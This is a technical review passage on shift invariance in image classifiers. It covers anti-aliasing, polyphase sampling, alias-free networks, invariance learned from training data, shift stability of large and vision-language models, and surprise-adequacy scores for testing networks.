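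Zhang tested VGG13 on CIFAR-10 with wrap-around shifts. The ordinary network was 88.1% consistent when trained without shifted images. The [1, 2, 1] blur raised this to 93.9%, and a wider blur with seven weights raised it to 98.1%. Training on shifted images raised the ordinary network's consistency to 96.6%, and adding the wide blur raised it further to 98.8%, though accuracy on shifted images fell slightly, from 93.8% to 93.2%.

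Zhang also tried learning the blur weights during training. Accuracy stayed about the same, but consistency fell from 98.4% to 97.3% for the filter with five weights. Training optimizes for correct labels and does not directly penalize a filter for becoming less smooth.

For ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, Zhang cropped shifted windows from larger images. The five-weight blur raised ResNet50's consistency from 89.2% to 91.3% and its accuracy from 76.2% to 77.0%. The gain in accuracy surprised him, since blurring removes information. The blurred network still gave different labels to almost 9% of the pairs of crops, probably in part because the two crops don't show quite the same scene and because Zhang left the first strided convolution unblurred to save computation.

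No blur can fully solve the problem because, as Azulay and Weiss had pointed out, the activation function creates new high frequencies. Chaman and Dokmanić show this with a single smooth wave. For example, a cosine that completes one cycle in 16 positions is far below the frequency at which keeping every second position would cause aliasing. The eight remaining values add up to zero both before and after a one-pixel shift. After ReLU, they add up to 2.41 for the original wave and 2.61 for the shifted one, a difference of about 8%.

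ReLU turns the smooth curve into one with sharp corners, and the two grids sample these corners at different points. Blurring afterwards doesn't help because the aliasing has already happened.

### Choosing the grid from the signal

Chaman and Dokmanić change which positions the network keeps, without removing the aliasing. With a stride of 2, a two-dimensional map contains four possible grids, one for each combination of even or odd rows and even or odd columns. The four smaller maps on these grids are called polyphase components. An ordinary network always keeps the same grid, so when the image moves by one pixel, the values that were on that grid land on another one and the network discards them.

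A wrap-round shift only reorders the four components and moves some of them by whole positions. Adaptive polyphase sampling therefore keeps the component with the largest norm (the square root of the sum of its squared values), which depends on the component's values and not on which grid they occupy. All channels of a layer use the same grid, and so does the shortcut path in a ResNet, which carries a layer's input past that layer.

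In the pooling example, the candidates are 0 1 0 1, with a norm of about 1.41, and 1 1 1 1, with a norm of 2. The method keeps 1 1 1 1 for both the original row and the shifted one. The output is stable but badly aliased, so a network can be invariant to shifts without representing the image faithfully. The stripes have vanished, and the average is 1, compared with 0.75 for the full intermediate row.

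ReLU preserves this stability because it applies the same function to every value. In every layer, the maps for an image and its shifted copy therefore differ at most by a shift, which global average pooling removes. The penultimate activations are then identical, and so is a surprise score computed from them. This isn't guaranteed for a network that flattens its last map, since that map may still be shifted.

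Chaman and Dokmanić trained networks on CIFAR-10 without shifted images, then tested them on images shifted by up to three pixels with wrap-around edges. An ordinary ResNet-18's predictions were consistent across shifts 90.9% of the time. Consistency was 98.2% for the same network with a five-weight blur and 100% with polyphase sampling. Polyphase sampling also raised accuracy on unshifted images from 92.0% to 94.0%. On ImageNet, with shifts of up to 32 pixels, consistency was 80.4% for the ordinary network, 87.9% with the blur and 100% with polyphase sampling.

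The networks with polyphase sampling were 100% consistent even before training because their invariance is built in. They also remained 100% consistent on upside-down images, while the blurred network's consistency fell to 89.2%.

The method can fail even with wrap-around shifts. If two components have exactly the same norm, the choice between them can depend on the shift. This happened for two of the 50,000 ImageNet test pictures in one network that also used blurring, and for ten in another. Maps of odd width cause more failures. On a ring of 15 positions, counting in steps of two switches from even to odd positions where the ring wraps around, so a shift no longer simply swaps the components. Consistency fell to 98.1% with pictures cropped to 30 by 30 pixels, which produce maps of odd width inside the network.

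*Learnable Polyphase Sampling for Shift Invariant and Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2022) replaces the fixed norm-based selection rule with a learned one. *Truly shift-equivariant convolutional neural networks with adaptive polyphase upsampling* (2021) deals with networks that must return a full-size map. The smaller maps for an image and its one-pixel shift can be identical, so the shift between them is lost. The proposed upsampling step restores it by putting the values back on the grid they came from.

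### Alias-free networks and fractions of a pixel

A camera that moves slightly rarely shifts its picture by a whole number of pixels. Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry (2023), in *Alias-Free Convnets*, use the sampling theorem to define what a fractional shift means. If x[n] are the pixel values and T is their spacing, there is exactly one curve z with no frequencies above the limit that passes through all of them, so that x[n] = z(nT). Shifting by any distance Δ means reading the same curve at other points:

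(τ_Δ x)[n] = z(nT + Δ)

A layer is equivariant in this stronger sense if it commutes with τ_Δ for every Δ, including fractions. The average of an alias-free map equals the constant part of its curve, which shifting doesn't change. Global average pooling therefore gives the same output at every shift if every earlier layer keeps its map free of aliasing.

ReLU can't meet this condition because the corners it creates contain arbitrarily high frequencies. A polynomial can, because a polynomial of degree d multiplies the highest frequency by at most d. For example, squaring a wave produces a constant and a wave of twice the frequency. Michaeli and colleagues therefore increase the resolution of the map, apply the polynomial, remove the frequencies that the original resolution can't represent, and downsample to that resolution.

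The resolution must grow by a factor of at least (d + 1)/2, where d is the degree of the polynomial. Let B be the highest frequency the original map can hold and z the factor by which the resolution grows. The finer map can hold frequencies up to zB, and the polynomial creates frequencies up to dB. Any frequency F between zB and 2zB folds back to 2zB − F, so the highest frequency folds to 2zB − dB. If this is at least B, the filter deletes all the folded frequencies, which gives z ≥ (d + 1)/2. For a polynomial of degree 2, the factor is 1.5.

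After an ideal blur, squaring preserves the global average even without the extra resolution, but cubing may not. Chaman and Dokmanić had argued that powers of any degree preserve it. For example, a wave with three samples per cycle can have the values 1, −0.5, −0.5, which become 0.5, 0.5, −1 after a shift of half a position. Each set adds up to 0 and its squares add up to 1.5, but the cubes add up to 0.75 before the shift and −0.75 after it.

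Michaeli and colleagues rebuilt ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional classifier, along these lines. They used degree-2 polynomials with learned coefficients and removed the high frequencies from each map directly. They also had to change the normalization layers, because ConvNeXt divides the values at each position by their spread, which creates new frequencies much as ReLU does. The replacement divides all the values in a layer by the same number.

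On ImageNet with wrap-around shifts, the ordinary ConvNeXt was 94.8% consistent. Polynomials, ideal filtering and the new normalization together raised this to 97.0%. Adding the extra resolution around the activation functions raised it to 100% for both whole-pixel and half-pixel shifts. Aliasing from the activation functions accounted for the last three percentage points, which supports the earlier argument that better blurring alone isn't enough.

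Another test measured accuracy under the worst shift, counting a picture as correct only if the network labelled it correctly at every shift in a given set. With half-pixel steps, the ordinary network's accuracy fell from 82.1% to 73.7%. The network with polyphase sampling fell from 82.1% to 79.7%, and the alias-free network stayed at 81.0%.

The alias-free network is about one percentage point less accurate on unshifted images, which Michaeli and colleagues attribute mainly to the new normalization. It also took 418 hours to train, compared with 84 for the ordinary network, and more than six times as long to make each prediction.

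### Later methods and vision transformers

Researchers have continued to look for invariant layers that need less computation or are more accurate. In *Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments*, Singh, Bosilj and Cielniak (2026) find the largest value in a feature map and centre a set of smooth, wave-like functions on it. They measure how strongly the map matches each function and build the smaller map from these numbers. When the map shifts with wrap-round edges, the functions move with its largest value, so the output stays exactly the same. Unlike polyphase sampling, this in principle protects even a network that flattens its last map.

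The method reached 100% consistency on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Singh and colleagues report 95.5% accuracy, compared with 94.5% for polyphase sampling. But the accuracies they list for the older methods match Chaman and Dokmanić's published figures to the second decimal place, even though they describe their results as averages over ten runs. The comparison may therefore combine separate experiments, and a one-point gap is weak evidence that the method is more accurate. They did not test the method on ImageNet, and it takes about ten times as long as max pooling.

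Vision transformers need a different fix because cutting the image into patches downsamples it with a large stride. In *Alias-Free ViT*, Michaeli and Soudry (2025) modified XCiT, a transformer that shrinks the image gradually through several convolutions. They replaced its strided convolutions with filtered ones, applied its activation functions at a higher resolution, and removed its positional encodings.

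They could keep XCiT's form of attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from different positions. Ordinary attention compares every pair of positions, while XCiT compares pairs of channels by multiplying their values at each position and adding up the products. If the image shifts, both channels shift by the same amount and the sum stays the same. These sums determine how the layer mixes its channels, so the layer's output shifts with its input.

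The results below are for ImageNet with wrap-around shifts. The ConvNeXt figures come from Michaeli and colleagues, and the XCiT figures come from Michaeli and Soudry.

| Network | Accuracy | Consistency, whole-pixel shifts | Consistency, half-pixel shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, ordinary | 82.1% | 94.8% | 92.0% |
| ConvNeXt, polyphase sampling | 82.1% | 100.0% | 93.2% |
| ConvNeXt, alias-free | 81.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
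| XCiT-Small, ordinary | 82.0% | 91.4% | 89.8% |
| XCiT-Small, polyphase sampling | 81.3% | 100.0% | 94.0% |
| XCiT-Small, alias-free | 81.8% | 99.5% | 99.4% |

Polyphase sampling helps much less with half-pixel shifts, because interpolation creates pixel values that were not on any of the original grids. The alias-free transformer falls just short of 100% consistency because Michaeli and Soudry kept its usual activation function, GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. When they replaced GELU with polynomials in a smaller version of the model, whole-pixel consistency rose to 99.7% but accuracy dropped from 70.4% to 65.8%. Training the alias-free XCiT-Small took 487 hours, about seven times as long as training the ordinary version.

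### What the guarantees cover

Polyphase sampling guarantees that f(T_t x) = f(x) for every image x, every whole-pixel wrap-round shift t and any weights. The guarantee requires convolutions that also wrap round, map sizes divisible by the stride, no ties between components, and global average pooling at the end. The alias-free ConvNeXt extends the equation to fractional wrap-round shifts, up to rounding error, provided that the values between pixels come from the curve z (sinc interpolation).

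Filling the gap with blank pixels produces a different picture, T_t x + d, where T_t x is the wrap-round version and d is the correction along the edges. The guarantee means that f(T_t x) equals f(x), but it doesn't limit how much adding d changes the response. The same applies to a window cropped from a larger scene, where d contains the difference between the new scenery and the strip that would have wrapped round. Michaeli and colleagues point out that no network can guarantee a constant response under shifts that lose information.

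Chaman and Dokmanić measured the effect on CIFAR-10 by adding three rows and columns of zeros on every side of each image and cropping a 32 by 32 window at random, which moves the picture by up to three pixels and fills the gap with zeros. The networks also used ordinary zero padding. Consistency with polyphase sampling fell from 100% to between 92.5% and 95.2%, depending on the network. The ordinary networks scored between 88.9% and 91.4%, and the best combination of polyphase sampling and blurring reached 96.3%. Most of the inconsistency that remains with polyphase sampling must come from the edges, because the downsampling no longer contributes any.

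The alias-free networks also did better on shifts that their guarantee doesn't cover. Michaeli and colleagues moved the cropping window by up to ten pixels and again counted only pictures that the network labelled correctly at every position. The alias-free ConvNeXt beat the ordinary one by 2.9 percentage points and polyphase sampling by 2. In a similar test with shifts of up to six pixels, Michaeli and Soudry found that their transformer did better than several others and that a plain vision transformer lost the most accuracy.

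Blank-filled and wrap-round shifts produce the same image when the object has a uniform margin at least as wide as the shift. Michaeli and colleagues give the example of retinal photographs, which show a bright disc on a plain background. The two shifts would also match for a Fashion-MNIST shirt with three black columns to its right, if it moved three pixels to the right. But Marhaba's diagonal shifts nearly always cut off part of the garment, so even an alias-free network could produce different activations.

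## Learned invariance and its dependence on the training pictures

Many classifiers have no built-in invariance to shifts, but their predictions usually change little when a familiar kind of picture moves by a few pixels. They learn this stability from training pictures in which objects appear at varied positions. How far it extends to other positions and other pictures depends on those training pictures.

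### What the training loss constrains

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, which measures how far the predictions are from the correct labels. With shift augmentation, the loss is

L(w) = Σ_i Σ_(t in S) ℓ(f_w(T_t x_i), y_i)

where f_w is the network with weights w, x_i and y_i are the training pictures and their labels, S is the set of shifts the designer chose, and ℓ is the penalty for one prediction. All shifted copies of a picture have the same label, so the loss is small only if the network gives that label a high probability at every shift in S. Its predictions for these pictures are then nearly constant, even if nothing in its structure requires this.

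The sum contains no term for shifts outside S or for pictures unlike the training ones. For example, take a dense unit with weights 1, 5, 1 and −2 that reads a row of four values. Suppose the training set contains only one pattern, a bar two positions wide, and S contains only shifts of zero and one. The unit's outputs are:

| Pattern | No shift | Shift of 1 | Shift of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar, 1 1 0 0 | 6 | 6 | −1 |
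| Dot, 1 0 0 0 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

The output is the same for the bar at its two training positions, but it changes when the bar is at the third position, and it varies with the dot's position. A unit with all four weights equal to 3 would also output 6 in both training cases, and its output would stay constant along each row of the table. Both units fit the training data equally well, so the loss does not favor the second, whose invariance extends to new cases. Experiments are needed to determine which kind of solution training finds in practice.

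The loss also depends only on the network's final output, so earlier activations can change as long as the right label stays probable. Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2023), in *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying*, compared small networks of five dense layers on handwritten digits shifted sideways by thirds of the picture's width, wrapping around at the edges. A network that learned from shifted copies was 96.2% accurate, and one with built-in invariance was 96.6%. But half the squared distance between the class scores for a digit and its shifted copy averaged 50.8 for the first network and zero for the second.

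They also plotted the penultimate activations of a network trained on digits rotated by multiples of 90 degrees. Different orientations of one digit often lay far apart, though still within the region of the correct class. The plot is only suggestive for shifts, because it shows rotations and its two-dimensional projection distorts distances. If shifts behave the same way, a surprise score could rise even in a network that had learned to give shifted images the same label.

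The designer can penalize such changes by adding the class-score error to the loss. This reduced the error under shifts from 50.8 to 0.01, but accuracy fell to 93.1%. Moskalev and colleagues suggest that the penalty makes the network less sensitive to every change in the picture, including useful ones. Their proof covers a linear network Wx and one transformation G. Gradient descent on the penalty shrinks W's response to the difference x − Gx and doesn't change its response to perpendicular directions, so the largest factor by which W can stretch an input can't grow. This doesn't establish a general loss of sensitivity, but the factor was considerably smaller in the nonlinear networks they trained with the penalty.

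### How often one pixel changes the label

Azulay and Weiss tested six convolutional classifiers trained on ImageNet with random crops, so each picture had appeared at many positions. They made one-pixel changes to 1,000 randomly chosen photographs. In some tests they shifted the crop window diagonally. In others they moved a small photograph, 100 pixels along its shorter side, inside a frame that was black or filled with averages of nearby pixels. In a separate test they left the small photograph in place and enlarged it by one pixel.

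People can't see the difference between the two pictures in any of these pairs. The table gives the share of photographs whose predicted label changed. The trained networks came from the software libraries Keras and PyTorch.

| Network | Moved window | Black frame |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16, Keras | 5% | 11% |
| VGG16, PyTorch | 6.2% | 18% |
| ResNet50, Keras | 14% | 29% |
| ResNet50, PyTorch | 6.1% | 20% |
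| DenseNet121, PyTorch | 6.8% | 19% |

The two versions of ResNet50 have the same basic architecture, but when the window was moved, one changed its label more than twice as often as the other. Differences in training or implementation evidently matter a lot.

A small change in probability can flip the label when two classes are almost tied, so Azulay and Weiss also measured the average change in the probability of the originally predicted class. For the Keras ResNet50, with the photographs in the black frame, it was 9.3 percentage points. This average covers all the photographs, including those that kept their label, so near-ties can't account for all of the instability.

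They then trained separate classifiers on the activations of intermediate layers. A one-pixel shift changed the label less than 5% of the time for classifiers trained on early layers, and more often for those trained on deeper layers. Training on random crops had evidently not compensated for the aliasing that builds up through the network.

### Typical and atypical photographs

Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle and fill the frame with it. Azulay and Weiss marked the eyes of Tibetan terriers in ImageNet and found that nearly all the pictures were centred close-ups of the face. The dataset's categories showed similar biases in position and size. Random cropping varies the framing, but only around the photographer's original choice, so a network can fit the training set without becoming invariant to shifts when the subject is a small dog in the corner of a field.

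If learned invariance is limited in this way, it should weaken as pictures depart from the usual framing. Azulay and Weiss varied the size of the photographs inside the black frame. When the photograph was about 220 pixels across, close to the usual input size, a one-pixel change altered the label about 10% of the time. At about 100 pixels, it altered the label about 30% of the time for the more modern networks.

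The black frame is itself unusual, so another test used ordinary crops of photographs to rule out its effect. A photograph's typicality was defined as the average correlation between its penultimate activations in ResNet50 and those of the ten most similar pictures in the whole training set. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the label of the most typical photographs, but it changed the label of the least typical ones nearly 30% of the time.

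In all three networks tested, the average change in probability was much larger for atypical photographs. Label flips alone would be weaker evidence, because atypical photographs may also be harder to classify, and a small change flips an uncertain label more easily. One network's confidence also predicted how stable the others would be, though less well than typicality did.

Typicality is similar to a surprise score, since both compare a picture's penultimate-layer activations with those recorded from the training pictures. Pictures that are atypical before they are shifted are also the ones whose predictions change most when they are.

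Anti-aliasing reduced the instability but did not remove this pattern. In networks with Zhang's blurred pooling, shifting the image by one pixel within the black frame still changed the label about 15% of the time. With ordinary crops, these networks were stable for typical photographs but changed up to 20% of their labels for atypical ones.

Azulay and Weiss tested augmentation by training three versions of ResNet50 on CIFAR-10. They trained one without augmentation, one on pictures shrunk and placed at different positions on a black background, and one on pictures enlarged and cropped. Each type of augmentation helped mainly within the range of sizes used in training, and they found no sign that the networks had learned a general rule about translation. But a small network without downsampling kept its predictions constant under translation, even for picture sizes absent from its training.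 Its accuracy was about 80%, similar to that of a version with downsampling.

Azulay and Weiss note that translation invariance for every possible picture may reduce accuracy on datasets with a strong framing bias. If photographers nearly always centre one kind of object, its position helps identify it.

### New objects, classes and datasets

Recognizing a new object where it never appeared in training is a harder test. In *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation*, Biscione and Bowers (2021) resized pictures from five datasets, including Fashion-MNIST, to 50 by 50 pixels and placed them at the middle of the left edge of a black 224 by 224 canvas. They trained networks on the pictures in that position and tested them on the same pictures all over the canvas, so any errors had to come from the change in position.

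Without earlier training, AlexNet and VGG16 were no better than chance at new locations. Of the seven networks, only DenseNet-121 was accurate on most datasets. ResNet-50 failed even though it uses global average pooling. Its errors formed a checkerboard pattern across the canvas, which suggests that downsampling caused them. Adding global average pooling to VGG16 raised its accuracy to 98%.

Every network did better if it had first learned to classify ImageNet photographs. On handwritten letters in 26 classes, ImageNet training raised VGG16's accuracy across the canvas from about 5% to 84%. Biscione and Bowers suspected that the random crops used in ImageNet training were responsible, so they replaced ImageNet with simple datasets whose objects appeared all over the canvas. In most cases the networks could then recognize new objects far from where they had learned them, but the results differed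 widely between datasets.

They also measured invariance in the penultimate layer. Let T(θ) be the average cosine similarity between the activations for an object at the left edge and the same object at location θ, and let U(θ) be the average similarity for two different objects at those locations. The measure is

I(θ) = (T(θ) − U(θ)) / (1 − U(θ))

The invariance score equals 1 if moving an object leaves the activations unchanged, and 0 if moving it changes them as much as replacing it with a different object. Without U, which measures the effect of replacing the object, a network that produced the same activations for every image would count as perfectly invariant.

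For networks with random weights, the measure was nearly always below 0.2. Training on objects placed all over the canvas raised it to nearly 1 for those objects and to an average of 0.83 for objects from other datasets. This is good evidence that a network without built-in invariance can learn a penultimate-layer response that stays fairly constant when an object moves, even for new shapes. However, the new objects had the same size and black background as the training objects.

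This invariance was easy to lose. Networks could recognize rendered 3D objects anywhere on the canvas with at least 95% accuracy, but their accuracy fell to 79.6% after further training on the same objects at the left edge. The invariance measure also fell.

Training on letters that together covered the whole canvas was not enough for full invariance either. When Biscione and Bowers divided the canvas into nine areas and showed only two letters in each, VGG16 recognized letters only in the areas where they had appeared. In another experiment, some letters appeared everywhere and others only in the upper right quadrant, and the network did not fully extend its invariance to the letters shown only in that quadrant. These results make sense because position helped to predict the label in both experiments, so a network could reduce its training loss by using position.

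Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, used handwritten Japanese characters in 49 classes, with 4,828 training pictures in the largest class and five in the smallest. They rotated each character at random in one dataset, varied its background brightness in another, and thickened or thinned its strokes in a third. They then measured how much the predicted probabilities changed when they transformed test pictures in the same way.

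The networks were much less invariant for small classes, although the transformations worked identically in every class. The trend remained when all classes had the same number of original characters and differed only in the number of transformed versions. Showing the networks pictures from small classes more often helped somewhat. Zhou and colleagues also trained a second network to imitate the transformations and used it to create new versions of these pictures. This made the classifiers' invariance more even across classes and improved accuracy on all six smaller benchmarks with every resampling method tested on them. On traffic signs, accuracy with the best method rose by four percentage points. The approach did not help on a dataset with more than 8,000 species.

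They did not test translations, so the result applies to shifts only by analogy. But it suggests that a network can be more stable for one class than another, which would matter for scores that compare a picture with a single class.

Results conflict on whether learned invariance survives when the whole dataset changes. Moskalev and colleagues mixed handwritten digits with growing proportions of Fashion-MNIST. Invariance learned from augmentation deteriorated quickly, even with a small proportion of Fashion-MNIST, but invariance held up in networks that had it built in and in those trained with the penalty on changing class scores. *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks* (2025), which studied linear and two-layer networks, found no significant deterioration when networks trained on digits were tested on a completely different dataset.

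Moskalev and colleagues compared softmax probabilities in a five-layer network, while *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks* measured the scaled variance of the outputs of two-layer networks. The second paper also found that invariance was harder to learn for networks with more parameters. Neither experiment used convolutional networks, so neither shows how quickly a convolutional classifier would lose its learned invariance.

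### Random and worst-case shifts

A network can be accurate on average across shifts and still fail at a particular position. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) compared accuracy under average and worst-case shifts. They moved pictures by up to about 10% of their width in each direction (three pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10, 24 for ImageNet) and filled the gaps with black. They measured worst-case accuracy by trying 25 shifts of each picture.

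| Dataset and training | Unshifted | Random shift | Worst of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 99.3% | 98.6% | 89.8% |
| MNIST, shifts and rotations | 99.5% | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| CIFAR-10, no augmentation by crops | 90.3% | 82.0% | 46.1% |
| CIFAR-10, standard with crops | 92.6% | 88.5% | 66.2% |
| CIFAR-10, shifts and rotations | 90.0% | 91.8% | 79.0% |
| CIFAR-10, worst of ten | 91.3% | 92.4% | 83.0% |
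| ImageNet, no augmentation by crops | 70.8% | 66.8% | 45.2% |
| ImageNet, standard with crops | 76.0% | 73.2% | 60.4% |
| ImageNet, shifts and rotations | 66.0% | 70.3% | 45.7% |
| ImageNet, worst of ten | 76.1% | 74.4% | 61.2% |

To train the "worst of ten" networks, Engstrom and colleagues tried ten random combinations of shift and rotation at each step and used the one with the highest loss. This made training about six times slower.

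Augmentation worked well on the two datasets of small pictures, but on ImageNet, adding random shifts and rotations reduced accuracy under the worst shift by nearly 15 percentage points. Networks trained this way on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet were also less accurate on unmoved pictures than on randomly shifted ones. Unmoved pictures without black edges had probably become unusual in their training sets.

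Learned invariance can also depend on how the gap left by a shift is filled. When Engstrom and colleagues trained with black edges and tested with mirrored ones, or the reverse, accuracy fell significantly. Training on a random mixture of the two gave roughly the same accuracy on each kind of edge as the better of the two single-fill trainings.

Networks still failed when shifts removed none of the picture. The test was repeated on ImageNet with enough black padding to keep the whole photograph in view, using new networks trained on the padded pictures. The standard network's accuracy under the worst shift was only 28.0%. In this setting, augmenting the training data with random shifts and rotations raised it to 45.3%.

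### Small camera movements and large pretrained models

Large models are trained on far more varied pictures than ImageNet contains. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, tested whether this makes them stable under the kind of shift a slight turn of the camera produces. They resized 1,000 ImageNet photographs to 256 by 256 pixels and cropped 224 by 224 windows at different positions. The object stayed in view in every window.

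To test the representation as well as the label, they found the nearest neighbour of a photograph's features among those of 1,300 pictures of the same class, then checked whether it changed when the window moved by one pixel. OpenCLIP was trained on two billion captioned pictures, and DINOv2 on a very large collection of unlabelled pictures. In the table, "worst" means that at least one of the one-pixel shifts caused a change.

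| Model | Accuracy | Neighbour changed, random | Neighbour changed, worst | Label changed, random | Label changed, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 76.7% | 24.0% | 53.7% | 5.5% | 13.6% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 78.3% | 16.9% | 40.8% | 3.9% | 10.2% |
| ConvNeXt-Large | 83.5% | 13.7% | 34.4% | 2.1% | 5.7% |
| OpenCLIP | 69.3% | 18.0% | 43.0% | 5.6% | 14.6% |
| DINOv2 | 84.1% | 15.2% | 37.6% | 2.4% | 6.6% |
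| ConvNeXt-Tiny, alias-free | 74.9% | 3.5% | 10.2% | 1.0% | 2.7% |

Shifman and Weiss summarize the worst-case results for OpenCLIP and DINOv2 as a significant change in representation for about 40% of the pictures. But a new nearest neighbour doesn't always mean a large change, because a tiny change in the features can swap two pictures that are almost equally close to the original. With a random shift rather than the worst one, DINOv2's nearest neighbour changed in 15% of cases and its label in only 2.4%.

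The failures also cluster on certain pictures. At least one of the eight one-pixel shifts changed DINOv2's neighbour for 38% of the pictures. If each shift independently changed the neighbour 15% of the time, that figure would be about 73%. This fits the earlier finding that some photographs are much less stable than others.

Their remedy changes only the network's input. A simple function scores every 140 by 140 crop of the picture, and the network receives only the crop with the highest score. The score depends only on the pixels inside the crop, so if the whole picture moves and the best crop stays in view, the function usually selects the same pixels, which produce identical activations. The crop doesn't need to be centred on the object, and even a fixed random filter works as the scoring function.

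For a 224 by 224 picture, such a crop fits at 85 positions along each axis. Shifting the picture by one pixel either way extends this to 87 possible positions, 83 of which are available in every shifted version. If the best crop is equally likely to be at any position, it stays available with probability (83/87)², or 91%. For shifts of up to nine pixels, the probability falls to 42%.

With DINOv2, the random filter reduced the share of pictures whose neighbour changed under the worst one-pixel shift from 37.6% to 5.3%. Accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.7%, and by about five percentage points for ConvNeXt-Large. Larger crops keep more of the picture but fit inside it at fewer positions. The method covers only whole-pixel shifts. If the crops may wrap round the edges, it guarantees that the response stays the same under every whole-pixel shift that also wraps round.

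Researchers have since found similar instability in vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) shifted pictures sideways by up to 16 pixels in steps of four, wrapping the edges around. In five open models, at least one shift changed the answer for 11% to 24% of pictures. The figures were 19% for GPT-4o and 17% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, commercial models that newer ones have since replaced. Individual shifts changed only 4% to 8% of answers. The models were more often right about pictures where their answers stayed the same.

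Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, found nearly the same rates in a newer model, Qwen3-VL-2B. Wrap-round shifts changed 6.2% of its answers, and 16.8% of pictures had at least one changed answer. The model's internal representation hardly changed, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99 between the original and shifted pictures. The paper also found that representations can change substantially while the answer stays the same, but its clearest example is text written over the picture. For shifts, the more striking result is that such a small internal change can alter the answer.

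The evidence on model size is mixed. Wani and colleagues report that larger models were more accurate but no more stable. But in Rosenfeld and colleagues' tests, shifts affected 24% of pictures for the three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model and 17% for the seven-billion-parameter one.

### Data or structure

Some researchers expect enough varied data to make structural guarantees unnecessary. Shifman and Weiss quote a suggestion by Gunasekar (2022) that the sheer size of extremely large datasets may produce robustness. Others argue that training can't replace a network whose structure determines how it responds to shifts.

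Several results support the first view. Augmentation greatly improved worst-case accuracy on small pictures, and the invariance of Biscione and Bowers's networks carried over to new objects. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) reached the conclusion in its title by comparing trained invariance with specialized architectures on two sets of small pictures. It also notes that researchers had mostly tested the specialized networks on random transformations, which is an easier test than using worst-case ones.

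Shifting a 360-degree panorama with wrap-round is equivalent to turning the camera. *Probing CLIP's Comprehension of 360-Degree Textual and Visual Semantics* (2026) describes versions of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, after further training on such shifts in multiples of 32 pixels. Their scores also stayed within a set bound at seven shift sizes absent from that training, such as 110 and 210 pixels. But these sizes lay within the range of the training shifts, and the statistical test concerned the typical change, so it doesn't guarantee a small change for every panorama.

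The evidence that architecture improves shift invariance is strongest in comparisons between otherwise similar networks. In Shifman and Weiss's table, the alias-free version of ConvNeXt-Tiny changed its nearest neighbour under the worst shift a quarter as often as the ordinary version, but it was 3.4 percentage points less accurate. In the smallest version of Michaeli and Soudry's transformer, alias-free design raised accuracy under the worst wrap-around shift from 50.9% to 69.9%, while accuracy on unshifted pictures stayed at about 70%.

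OpenCLIP and DINOv2 were trained on very large datasets but did not gain a comparable advantage. Their nearest neighbours changed more often than those of ConvNeXt-Large, which was trained only on ImageNet. This is evidence that data at this scale is not sufficient for invariance, but it doesn't show that additional data is useless, because the models also differ in architecture.

The advantage of the alias-free structure also depends on the measure used. With realistic shifts of up to nine pixels, the worst shift changed the label for 12.3% of pictures in the alias-free network and 14.4% in ConvNeXt-Large. It changed the nearest neighbour for 45% and 71% of pictures, respectively. A larger ordinary network can therefore have labels almost as stable as those of an alias-free network, even though its representation is much less stable.

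## Surprise scores: comparing activations with those of a class

Surprise scores compare an image's activations with those recorded in training. The scores below summarize the same recorded activations in different ways.

### The record of training activations

Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, proposed surprise scores for software testing. Existing measures, such as the share of units that a set of test pictures activates above a fixed level, gave little information about any single picture and didn't show how far an activation lay outside the range seen in training.

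Kim and colleagues run every training picture x through the trained network and store its activations as a vector α(x), with one entry per unit. They then run a new picture through the network and compare its vector with the stored ones. For a classifier, they use only the training pictures that the network assigns to the same class as the new one. If a network mistakes a boot for a shirt, the boot's activations may be common in the training set as a whole but very rare among the pictures the network classifies as shirts.

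They thought a good test set should contain pictures with a wide range of surprise scores, including high ones, up to some limit. A picture of a traffic sign would get a high score from an animal classifier, but it would be of little use for testing how well the classifier recognizes animals.

### Density, distance and covariance

Let D_k be the set of training pictures that the network assigns to class k, and n their number. The likelihood-based score, LSA, is

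LSA(x) = −log [ (1/n) Σ_(z in D_k) K(α(x) − α(z)) ]

where K is a Gaussian function, largest when its argument is zero. This is kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump on every training vector and averages the heights of the bumps at the new vector. The average is low where training vectors are sparse, and the negative logarithm turns a low density into a high score.

LSA assumes that the density varies smoothly over distances comparable to the width of the bumps, and that there are enough training vectors to estimate it. It doesn't assume that the activations are normally distributed. The density is harder to estimate in large layers, because a few thousand points are very sparse in a space of hundreds of dimensions. Kim and colleagues used one layer at a time and left out units whose activations hardly varied. They couldn't compute LSA over all the units at once because of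 lost numerical precision.

The distance-based score, DSA, uses individual training pictures:

DSA(x) = ‖α(x) − α(a)‖ / ‖α(a) − α(b)‖

Here a is the training picture nearest to x in the predicted class, and b is the training picture nearest to a in any other class. The denominator is therefore the distance from a to the other class, which may differ from x's distance to that class.

Suppose a layer has two units and the training set contains shirts at (1, 1) and (2, 1) and a coat at (5, 1). If the network classifies a new picture at (3, 1) as a shirt, its nearest shirt is 1 away, and that shirt is 3 from the coat, so its DSA is 1/3, or about 0.33. For a new shirt at (2, 4), both distances are 3, so its DSA is 1. Kim and colleagues designed the score to pick out pictures near a class boundary, but the second picture scores higher even though it is farther from the coat.

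DSA makes no assumption about the shape of a class, but it does assume that Euclidean distance is meaningful, and units with large activations count for more in that distance. The score also depends on individual training pictures, so one very unusual picture in the training set can make similar new pictures look normal.

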